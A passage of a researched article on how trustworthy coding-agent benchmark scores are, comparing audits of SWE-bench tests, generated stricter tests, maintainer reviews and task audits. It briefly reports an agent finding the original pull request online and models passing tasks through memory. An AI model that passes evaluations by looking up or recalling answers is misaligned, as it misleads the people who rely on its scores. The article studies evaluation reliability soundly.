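The estimate changes slightly with the method. Of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample, 11 had already failed the full suite. The other 11 were among the 66 sampled patches that had passed it, so one in six of those was incorrect. Applying this fraction to the 215 divergent patches that passed the full suite gives 36 incorrect patches. Adding the 68 known failures gives 104, or 11.8%.

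The size of the sample matters more. The researchers put its margin of error at about nine points either way, so the share of incorrect passes could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The 51 uncertain patches matter most, because if all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. None of these numbers includes wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference. So 11% is best read as the share of passes that careful reviewers can show to be wrong, and the true share is probably higher.

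### Adding tests to the benchmark itself

PatchDiff compares one patch at a time with the gold patch. Other researchers have tried to improve the benchmark's own tests, so that every later submission must pass the stronger tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to add tests to SWE-bench Lite and Verified. Given the issue and the existing tests, the model picks the test files to extend, then the functions, then the lines, and writes up to 61 versions of the new tests. UTBoost runs them on the gold patch and on agents' passing patches. Where the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

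One task was to make Seaborn, a plotting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data in which both x and y had missing values. UTBoost added a case in which only x did. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, which left them with different lengths and caused an error. The patch is wrong because the issue requires the fit to work when either input has missing values.

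Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 of the 300 Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 170 of 599 previously passing patches on Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 on Verified (15.7%) failed the new tests. These percentages cover only the tasks with weak tests, so the share of all passing patches that failed would be far smaller.

The paper's best-known figure is 345 wrong patches, but not all of them failed a new test. SWE-bench's script reads test results from a printed log, and it misread the log whenever a test's name and its result were on different lines. For one Django test, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Fixing this overturned 64 passes on Lite and 79 on Verified, where the new tests overturned only slightly more.

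Together, the corrections moved 18 of 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. The moves near the top of Verified were small. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

UTBoost can find a gap in a benchmark's tests only if an agent has already produced a wrong patch that passes because of that gap. SWE-ABS, a later project with the same lead author, Boxi Yu, avoids this limitation by generating its own wrong patches.

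### How SWE-ABS strengthens a task

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that cover unusual cases. It then checks whether any of the new tests fit the gold patch too closely, for example by requiring an error message to match word for word, and loosens those that do. Next, the system works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model then writes more tests to reach any of these lines that the tests don't yet run.

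Tests can run a line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for mistakes that the tests still miss. GPT-5 writes mutants, which are altered versions of the gold patch that pass the original tests but should be subtly wrong. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. The model then writes a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

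More tests can catch errors like the one in a mutant for Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix was meant to make commands in a certain file format work in upper or lower case, including the word NO, which marks a missing value. The gold patch accepts any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the original tests use only "NO" and "no".

*SWE-ABS* reports what happened when the researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading Verified entries at the end of 2025. They also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches:

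| Added tests | Tasks with at least one pass overturned | Passes overturned | Average fall in resolve rate | Correlation of old and new ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with overfitted tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected by hand | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 points | 0.82 |

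UTBoost's tests had caught wrong patches on 26 Verified tasks a year earlier, but they caught them on only 10 with these newer agents, probably because the newer agents had stopped making some of the old mistakes. The paper's claim to strengthen 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost is based on the lower number. Using the original 26, the ratio is just under ten.

Most of the gain came from the simplest step, the first batch of tests, which overturned passes on 190 tasks before any analysis of untested lines. Covering the untested lines raised this to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the GPT-4o that UTBoost used, and it was also given the gold patch, so these two changes may explain more of the improvement than the later steps do.

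The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, but the number of rank changes is a poor measure of how far scores fell. The agents started within 8.4 points of each other, so losing a few tasks can change an agent's rank. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of them while lowering scores by less than a point.

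The correlation is more informative. It equals 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated, so a fall to 0.82 means the ranking changed moderately. The ranking changed because the agents lost very different numbers of points. OpenHands with GPT-5 lost 10.6 points and rose from 20th to 11th, while a June 2025 version of the agent Warp lost 18.4 points and fell from 26th to last.

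SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests weren't stronger. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, SWE-ABS overturned at least one pass on 97 (64.7%), and scores fell by 16.5 points on average. The comparison makes Pro's tests look somewhat weaker than they are, because the Pro sample includes only tasks that some agent had passed, while the Verified total also includes tasks that nobody passed.

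### The Django database-password task

The 19.8% of patches can be counted as wrong only if the new tests are fair. The opening example in *SWE-ABS* is a good place to check whether they are.

Django has a command that starts psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases, and logs the user in with the password from the project's settings. The old code wrote the password to a temporary file for psql to read. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring proposed the simpler method of starting psql with Python's subprocess.run function and passing the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts.

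The gold patch converts the password to text with str(passwd) before storing it, while 25 of the agents' patches store passwd unchanged. They behave the same with an ordinary password. But if someone writes the password 123456 in the settings without quotation marks, Python treats it as a number, and subprocess.run raises an error when an environment variable isn't text. The command therefore crashes with those 25 patches but works with the gold patch.

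The original tests don't catch this. The developers' change, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, shows that the tests use only text passwords, including one with a colon and one with an accented letter. They also replace subprocess.run with a stand-in that records the password without starting a process, so a numeric password wouldn't cause a crash there anyway. SWE-ABS added a test that requires a numeric password to be converted to text, and all 25 patches fail it. Each of the 30 agents has at most one patch for this task, so at least five in six of the patches that had passed now fail.

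*SWE-ABS* calls these patches incorrect and treats converting the password to text as part of the requirement, but Bowring doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The old code converted the port number to text but not the password, so it too would have crashed on a numeric password when it called `replace`, a function Python's numbers don't have. The 25 patches therefore do what the issue asks and break nothing that used to work.

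PatchDiff's reviewers accepted a patch if it did what the issue required and introduced no errors. By that standard, these 25 patches are correct, or at worst uncertain, though converting the password is a sensible precaution that a code reviewer might well ask for.

Other rejections are much easier to defend. A Django issue asked for the "Save as new" button to depend on whether the user may add records, instead of whether the user may change them. One agent's patch required both permissions. SWE-ABS added a test with a user who may add records but not change them, and the patch hid the button, contrary to the issue.

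### When a test copies the gold patch

The password task is a mild case of a general problem with using a gold patch to judge other patches. Writing any working program involves many small choices that the task doesn't specify, and a test written from the gold patch can require those same choices. Correct patches that differ then fail, so tests added to catch false positives can create false negatives.

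*SWE-ABS* includes an example of a generated test that is stricter than the issue. Pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed when displaying certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and also cuts it to 42 characters. A generated test then required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, although the issue sets no limit and the function that the gold patch calls allows 240 by default. A patch that stopped the crash but used the default limit could fail this test.

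*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, proposes a sensible standard. If a patch behaves differently from the gold patch, that is strong evidence of a mistake when the software should handle the input and the right output follows from the requirement. Otherwise it is a reason to look more closely. The Seaborn and "Save as new" patches fail by this standard, but the 25 password patches and the Matplotlib patch don't clearly fail.

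PatchDiff follows the standard most closely, because a person judges each difference and may answer "uncertain", but this leaves two thirds of the sampled cases undecided. UTBoost also relies on human judgement, but its two reviewers had to agree on whether the original tests were inadequate, which has a yes-or-no answer even when the issue is vague.

SWE-ABS has more safeguards, but the automatic ones are weaker than they look. The loosening step relies on a model to detect when its own tests are too strict. Equivalent mutants could provide a better check, since a fair test has to accept a correct patch that differs from the gold patch. But the system instructs the model to write wrong mutants, so it gets equivalent ones only by accident. The paper's example is the gold patch with a comment missing, which runs the same code and therefore passes every test the gold patch passes, including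 unfair ones.

The system's instructions to the model also require a mutant to behave differently from the gold patch, and describe any such behaviour as subtly incorrect. The relevance check excludes some arbitrary differences, such as a changed setting whose value the issue never specified. But this stage still largely assumes that a different result is wrong, which critics dispute.

The researchers then inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks had tests that still enforced details of the gold patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the main results. The paper describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an unfair test. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require a set of patches already known to be correct.

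The 53 tasks account for a disproportionate share of the overturned passes, 501 of 2,184 (23%). Those rejections depend on how well the researchers repaired the tests. The hand inspection also had limits, since the numeric-password test remained in use as the paper's leading example.

The researchers examined 100 rejected patches individually, and put 47 down to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. We can't tell from this how many rejections were fair, because every category is a type of error and there is none for a correct patch. The categorisation also varied somewhat, as the *SWE-ABS* conference slides, also based on 100 patches, give 46 and 29.

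The result also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 Verified tasks, tests from GPT-5 lowered scores by 19.4 points on average, and tests from the open-weight model GLM-4.7 lowered them by 15.9. Tests from both models overturned passes on 31 of the 50 tasks. The two sets of tests therefore give different results for a fair number of patches, and without an independent check we can't say whether GPT-5 found more real mistakes or wrote stricter tests.

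SWE-ABS rejects 19.8% of passing patches, which falls between PatchDiff's two figures for Verified, 11% certainly incorrect and 29.6% different in some way. The agents weren't the same, so the comparison is imprecise, but this is what we would expect if SWE-ABS rejects the patches that are clearly wrong along with some that differ only in behaviour the issue doesn't specify. Until somebody judges a random sample of its rejections against the issues, "one in five" is better read as the share of passes that fail stricter tests than as the share that are wrong.

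*SWEPatchTest* (2026) takes a more promising approach to checking generated tests. It draws on 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks, and drops those whose official tests are weak or tied to one implementation. It collects correct and incorrect patches for each remaining task. A set of generated tests then has to reject the incorrect patches and accept the correct ones, including those that solve the problem differently from the gold patch. For example, a test that required exactly 42 characters of output would lose credit if a correct patch printed 43.

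## Asking maintainers whether they would merge passing patches

PatchDiff's reviewers couldn't judge two thirds of the patches they examined, because those patches differed from the gold patch in behaviour that the issue didn't specify. In a real project, a maintainer settles such points, but the maintainer is deciding whether to merge the patch, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether it is correct.

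### How METR ran its reviews

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The patches came from Epoch AI's published runs of five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. The maintainers reviewed all 265 of these passing patches and 31 that had failed, 296 in total.

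METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project from before the fix, and maintainers reviewed it there much as they would any pull request. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason if they rejected it. They also estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. Each maintainer saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made later reviews harsher or more lenient.

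METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This matters because some maintainers reject code simply because they suspect an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality generated work. The maintainers' reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR's reviewers may still have guessed the source of some patches, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

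The reviews differed from normal ones in a few ways. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones, and it removed stray debugging files from the patches. Both choices favoured the agents. The maintainers also didn't have the automated checks that projects normally run on a pull request, because METR couldn't keep these running on such old versions of the code, so METR told them instead that the patches had passed a set of tests.

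### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree, and a project's standards can change over the years. To find out how much this affected the results, METR also had the maintainers review 47 gold patches, without telling them that the projects had merged these patches long ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

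Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

The models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or about 56%. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21% of attempts, so the maintainers accepted roughly 38% of the passing patches. Adjusted by dividing by 0.68, this rises to about 55%, in line with METR's summary that maintainers would reject roughly half. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives the unadjusted rejection rate as between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

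The 68% is based on only 47 gold patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The adjusted acceptance rate for passing patches could therefore be from about 47% to 69%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one in ten bad patches, the share of passing patches that deserved merging would be (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 48%, instead of 55%.

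METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches reached roughly that level. The unadjusted gap shrank to 23.8 points, meaning about 57% of the agents' passing patches reached it. So maintainers did reject some nearly finished patches over small details, from both people and agents, but those rejections don't account for the whole gap.

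All these figures assume that every patch that failed the tests was unmergeable. This assumption probably changes the results little. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, but METR checked 27 tasks and found only one where the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch.

### Correct patches and mergeable patches

A patch is correct if it does what the task asks and breaks nothing else. It is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands, which usually also requires readable code that follows the project's conventions. A rejected patch is therefore not necessarily a false positive, so the 62% of passing patches that the maintainers rejected can't be compared directly with PatchDiff's 11%.

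METR's reasons for rejection help to separate incorrect patches from those rejected on other grounds. Only two of the four categories concern correctness. "Core functionality" means the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs, and "breaks other code" means it damages something elsewhere. "Code quality" covers code that is wordy or ignores the project's standards, and the fourth category holds rejections with no recorded reason.

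The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality problems among its passing patches.
- Claude Opus 4 got few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
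- GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

The test score and the acceptance rate suggested different amounts of progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The newer model wrote more code that worked, but maintainers still wouldn't have merged much of it.

METR's maintainers seldom rejected a patch for breaking other code. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that this suggests passing patches work for the project. That may be too generous, because the maintainers had no automated checks and could have missed many such problems by reading alone. Half of the patches that PatchDiff's reviewers confirmed as incorrect did what was requested but broke something else, and the researchers found these by generating and running tests.

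A maintainer's approval is useful evidence that a patch is correct, but maintainers also merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to speed up software. Only 18 met the study's standard for delivering the improvement, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change helped. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects.

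### METR's earlier study of 18 harder tasks

The March study grew out of a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), which shows more clearly what a correct but unmergeable patch looks like. *Research Update* used 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, and their patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the gold patches in the March study.

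Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, excluding runs in which it found the original pull request online. METR's staff reviewed one patch from each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and none was mergeable.

One of the passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The developers' 26 tests covered emoji with different skin tones, text in Hindi and Chinese, and negative positions. The agent's function passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the developers' version. But the agent wrote its own code to count the characters, although the library already had a function for this, and added unnecessary argument checks. The patch also had too few tests, inadequate documentation and formatting errors. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes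 to fix it.

Another patch was harder to judge for correctness. The task was to add a function that runs a given piece of code on each element of an array. The agent's version skipped empty slots and returned the array, whereas the developers' version included empty slots and returned nothing. Neither the issue nor the tests covered these differences, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right. METR counted the core functionality as correct but rejected the patch for its tests, documentation and formatting.

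The popular summary of this study, that 38% of patches passed and 0% were mergeable, is based on four passing patches. If maintainers would accept 38% of passing patches, as in the March study before adjustment, the chance that they would accept none of the four would still be about 15%. The standards also differed, because all four patches lacked adequate tests, which was enough to fail them here, but METR told maintainers in the later study to ignore that problem.

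The estimated repair times are more informative than the 0%. METR estimated that the four passing patches would take 26 minutes each to make mergeable, about a third of the time the developers needed for the average task. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, but they suggest that the agent had done a good part of the work.

### Whether the gap is growing

If test scores rise faster than maintainers' acceptance, benchmark progress will increasingly overstate practical progress. METR found weak signs of this. The table shows its estimates, with standard errors in brackets (the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate):

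| What METR counted | Average gap, points | Change in the gap, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, before adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| All five models, after adjustment | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
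| pytest tasks, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend is much less consistent. Leaving out only GPT-5, as in the third row, makes the trend statistically indistinguishable from zero. On scikit-learn, the one project with two reviewers, the estimated trend has the opposite sign. The pytest gap is more than twice the scikit-learn gap, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the agents did worse on that project or the reviewer was stricter.

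Even if the gap is really widening, passing patches may not be getting worse. METR's two estimates for all five models imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. Suppose maintainers always accepted 55% of passing patches. The gap would then be 45% of the test score, and would widen by nearly 13 points a year as test scores rose. The adjusted estimate is smaller, at 9.6 points, so these data are consistent with maintainers accepting a constant or even slightly growing share of passing patches.

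METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These numbers are less reliable than the percentages, because most Verified tasks take a person less than an hour and METR sometimes had to extrapolate beyond them. They also appear to omit the 68% adjustment to the maintainers' decisions, and that omission would make the difference look larger.

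### One attempt, and no reply to the reviewer

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas people usually revise a pull request after review. The gold patches had already been through that process. An agent could probably fix many of the code quality problems if someone pointed them out, or avoid them if its instructions described the project's standards.

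METR also acknowledges that the study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, that the issues are old, and that the maintainers may have recognised some of the gold patches. Recognition would probably have raised the 68%, making the agents look worse by comparison.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the rejection rates don't describe current agents. Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers, made a similar point about his own results, arguing that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. One maintainer's experience fits this: de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software now involve AI,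 and writes that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. That is one person's impression of one project, and it doesn't provide a new rejection rate.

### Merge rates on real projects

Public records of pull requests offer far more data than any panel of reviewers. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged about 71% of them, ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates are not directly comparable with METR's much lower results, because a person can discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request and ask for revisions afterwards. The records also include easier kinds of work, with 84% of documentation changes merged but only 64% of bug fixes.

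Projects also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 bug fixes and lists workflow and timing problems among the causes, along with failing tests and incomplete fixes. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, now refuse all pull requests from outsiders. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they didn't treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a patch, but cared whether somebody had tested it and would take responsibility for it later, which nobody does for a benchmark patch.

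### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Paying maintainers to read every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to record maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists what a patch must do to be mergeable, and tests and a language model check new patches against the list. A patch that fails any item marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

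Maintainers can block a patch even when its output is correct. One task was to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker. One could also call the patch incomplete, since the task asked for the helper to handle every warning message, so the line between correctness and quality isn't always sharp.

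Opus 4.8 scored highest at FrontierCode's launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are average scores on the maintainers' lists, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Cognition has since replaced this version on its leaderboard with FrontierCode 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Lu and colleagues report no equivalent of METR's 68%, such as how often a second maintainer from the same project would agree with the list. They describe their advertised 81% improvement in grading accuracy both as a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's and as 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications would also include correct patches that the grader rejects, and a stricter list of requirements could easily reduce false positives while increasing these rejections.

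## Auditing the tasks and their graders

Reviewing individual patches does not change the benchmark, so auditors have to repeat the work for every new model. They can instead examine each task, reading its description, gold patch and tests together to see which correct patches the tests would reject and which wrong ones they would accept. One fault in a task can affect the verdict on every patch submitted for it.

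### OpenAI's audit of 138 Verified tasks

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. Another team then checked every fault they reported.

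The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests were what OpenAI calls narrow, meaning they enforce implementation details that the description doesn't mention. In 26 the tests were wide, meaning they check for functionality that the description doesn't ask for. The other 7 had assorted problems.

Task 4551, from the Python code checker pylint, has a narrow test. The issue is a request for pylint's class diagrams to show type hints, the labels programmers add to indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to introduce a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports it by name. If a patch does the same job without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run.

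The tests for SymPy task 18199 are too wide. The function nthroot_mod finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p, but it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The task description contains only the first issue, but the tests cover all three issues. Models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other issues.

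The 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because the sample wasn't random. Tests that reject correct patches make models fail, so a sample of tasks that a model often failed was bound to contain many such tests. If none of the other 362 tasks had a serious fault, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The audit supports that figure as a minimum but doesn't estimate how much higher the true share might be.

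The same choice of sample also hides false positives. If almost any patch could pass a task's tests, o3 would have solved the task nearly every time, and the task would not have been among the 138. Verified contains some tests that are too lenient. The fix for one Django issue should stop a table's default sort order from affecting how a query groups its rows, but the tests use only the default order. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch that passes these tests but breaks queries that specify their own order.

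OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro because its memory probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark. It audited Pro's tests only after giving this advice.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

By July 2026, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI began its second audit with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. These tasks then went through two separate reviews.

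In one review, investigator agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran the tests, read the project's code and studied the models' failed attempts. Reading the code helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a competent programmer could fill by looking at nearby files. The agents went over each task several times, and a researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken.

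In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI rounded the two results to "~30%".

Most of the faults make correct patches fail. The tests are too strict, the description leaves out something the tests require, or it points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Only one of OpenAI's categories, low-coverage tests, directly lets an incomplete fix pass. In the agents' review, 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) fell into this category. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% (about 69 tasks), and this was the largest difference between the two reviews.

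Both figures probably underestimate how many Pro tasks can produce false positives. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record. The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, and a task with several faults may be counted under a fault other than the one that allows false positives. By comparison, SWE-ABS generated tests that overturned at least one pass on 97 of 150 Pro tasks, though some of those tests required more than the task specified.

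A model can pass a broken task. The leading model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound and the engineers only 482. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers', whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

Other groups have audited the same 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revised edition of the benchmark. Its developers first had a language model compare each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks after a person reviewed the results. They then ran four agent configurations on every task and flagged 39 more based on the failures. In total, they removed 89 tasks and repaired 391. Aggarwal and Hu's smaller revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from 119 publicly reported problem tasks and changed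 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWEPatchTest* needed reliable tests for its own benchmark, so it used a language model to score the official ones from 0 to 100 and set a minimum of 80.

| Audit of the 731 public Pro tasks | Tasks at fault |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified, tasks revised | 102 (14.0%) |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 249 (34.1%) |
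| *SWEPatchTest*, tests scoring below 80 | 270 (36.9%) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tasks repaired or removed | 480 (65.7%) |

The range is wide, probably because the auditors had different thresholds. A developer who is revising a benchmark will fix a small ambiguity that OpenAI's reviewers might have considered tolerable. So the claim that "30% of Pro is broken" depends on how strictly "broken" is defined, and many more tasks have some identifiable fault.

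Repairing a task by adding a missing name to its description, as Pro's designers did, makes a narrow test fair but can also reveal how the developers built the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tries to separate names an agent needs, because the tests call them, from names that only reveal implementation choices.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement. It called instead for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

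### Datacurve's error rates and their denominators

Datacurve had released a benchmark of this kind, DeepSWE, in May 2026. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks, all written from scratch, from 91 open-source projects, with hand-written graders that check what the software does and not how the code is organised. Datacurve published it with an audit that compared DeepSWE's graders with Pro's.

The company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran 10 agent configurations on each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model judge read each transcript and patch and decided whether the code solved the task. On Pro, the graders accepted patches that the judge considered wrong at a rate of 8.5% and rejected patches it considered correct at a rate of 24%. On DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

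*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, a commentary on the release, describes a typical wrong rejection. The developers' pull request had moved some logic into a private helper function called parseRpmQfLine, which the tests imported. An agent wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it. Its patch did the same thing but failed because the tests couldn't find the helper.

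The commentary, much like VentureBeat, describes the 24% as a share of correct solutions and the 8.5% as a share of incorrect ones. This can't be right, because it also reports that the judge disagreed with Pro's graders on 33% of attempts. If the graders got 24% of correct patches and 8.5% of incorrect ones wrong, their overall error rate couldn't exceed 24%. The same is true if the figures are shares of the failures and passes. If they are shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%, which rounds to 33%. DeepSWE's 0.3% and 1.1% likewise add up to the 1.4% the commentary gives for that benchmark.

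The rates are therefore shares of all attempts, so 75.5% is the right one of the three corrections worked out earlier for an observed Pro score of 60%. Comparing the 8.5% with error rates for passing patches requires dividing it by the pass rate. If half the attempts had passed, for example, 17% of the passes would have been wrong.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that Datacurve had an interest in both halves of the comparison. AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a talk by Datacurve engineer James Shi, notes that the company sells training data for coding and that DeepSWE is part of its effort to show what good data is worth. Datacurve did publish the judge's labels and the transcripts so that others could check them.

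The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 attempts, because all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests. A single Pro task with very weak tests could contribute up to 3.3 percentage points of the 8.5% false positives, and three such tasks could account for all of them.

Nobody had measured the judge's accuracy against human verdicts. As AI Engineer points out, Datacurve's later technical report presents the numbers as disagreements between judge and grader, which is more accurate than calling them errors. The 1.4% for DeepSWE is limited evidence that the judge seldom makes mistakes. A careless judge would disagree with any grader, but Datacurve had used a language model during construction to find attempts that a grader might misjudge, and people then fixed the grader. If that model and the judge overlook the same things, they will agree about DeepSWE even where both are wrong. Pro's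 graders never went through this process, so the comparison favours DeepSWE.

### Outside audits of DeepSWE

The simplest check on a grader is whether it accepts the reference solution. A few days after DeepSWE's release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran this check on all 113 tasks for less than a dollar. At first every task failed because the rented cloud machine lacked a component that the grading software needed. With that component installed, the reference solutions for four tasks still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran those tasks alone.

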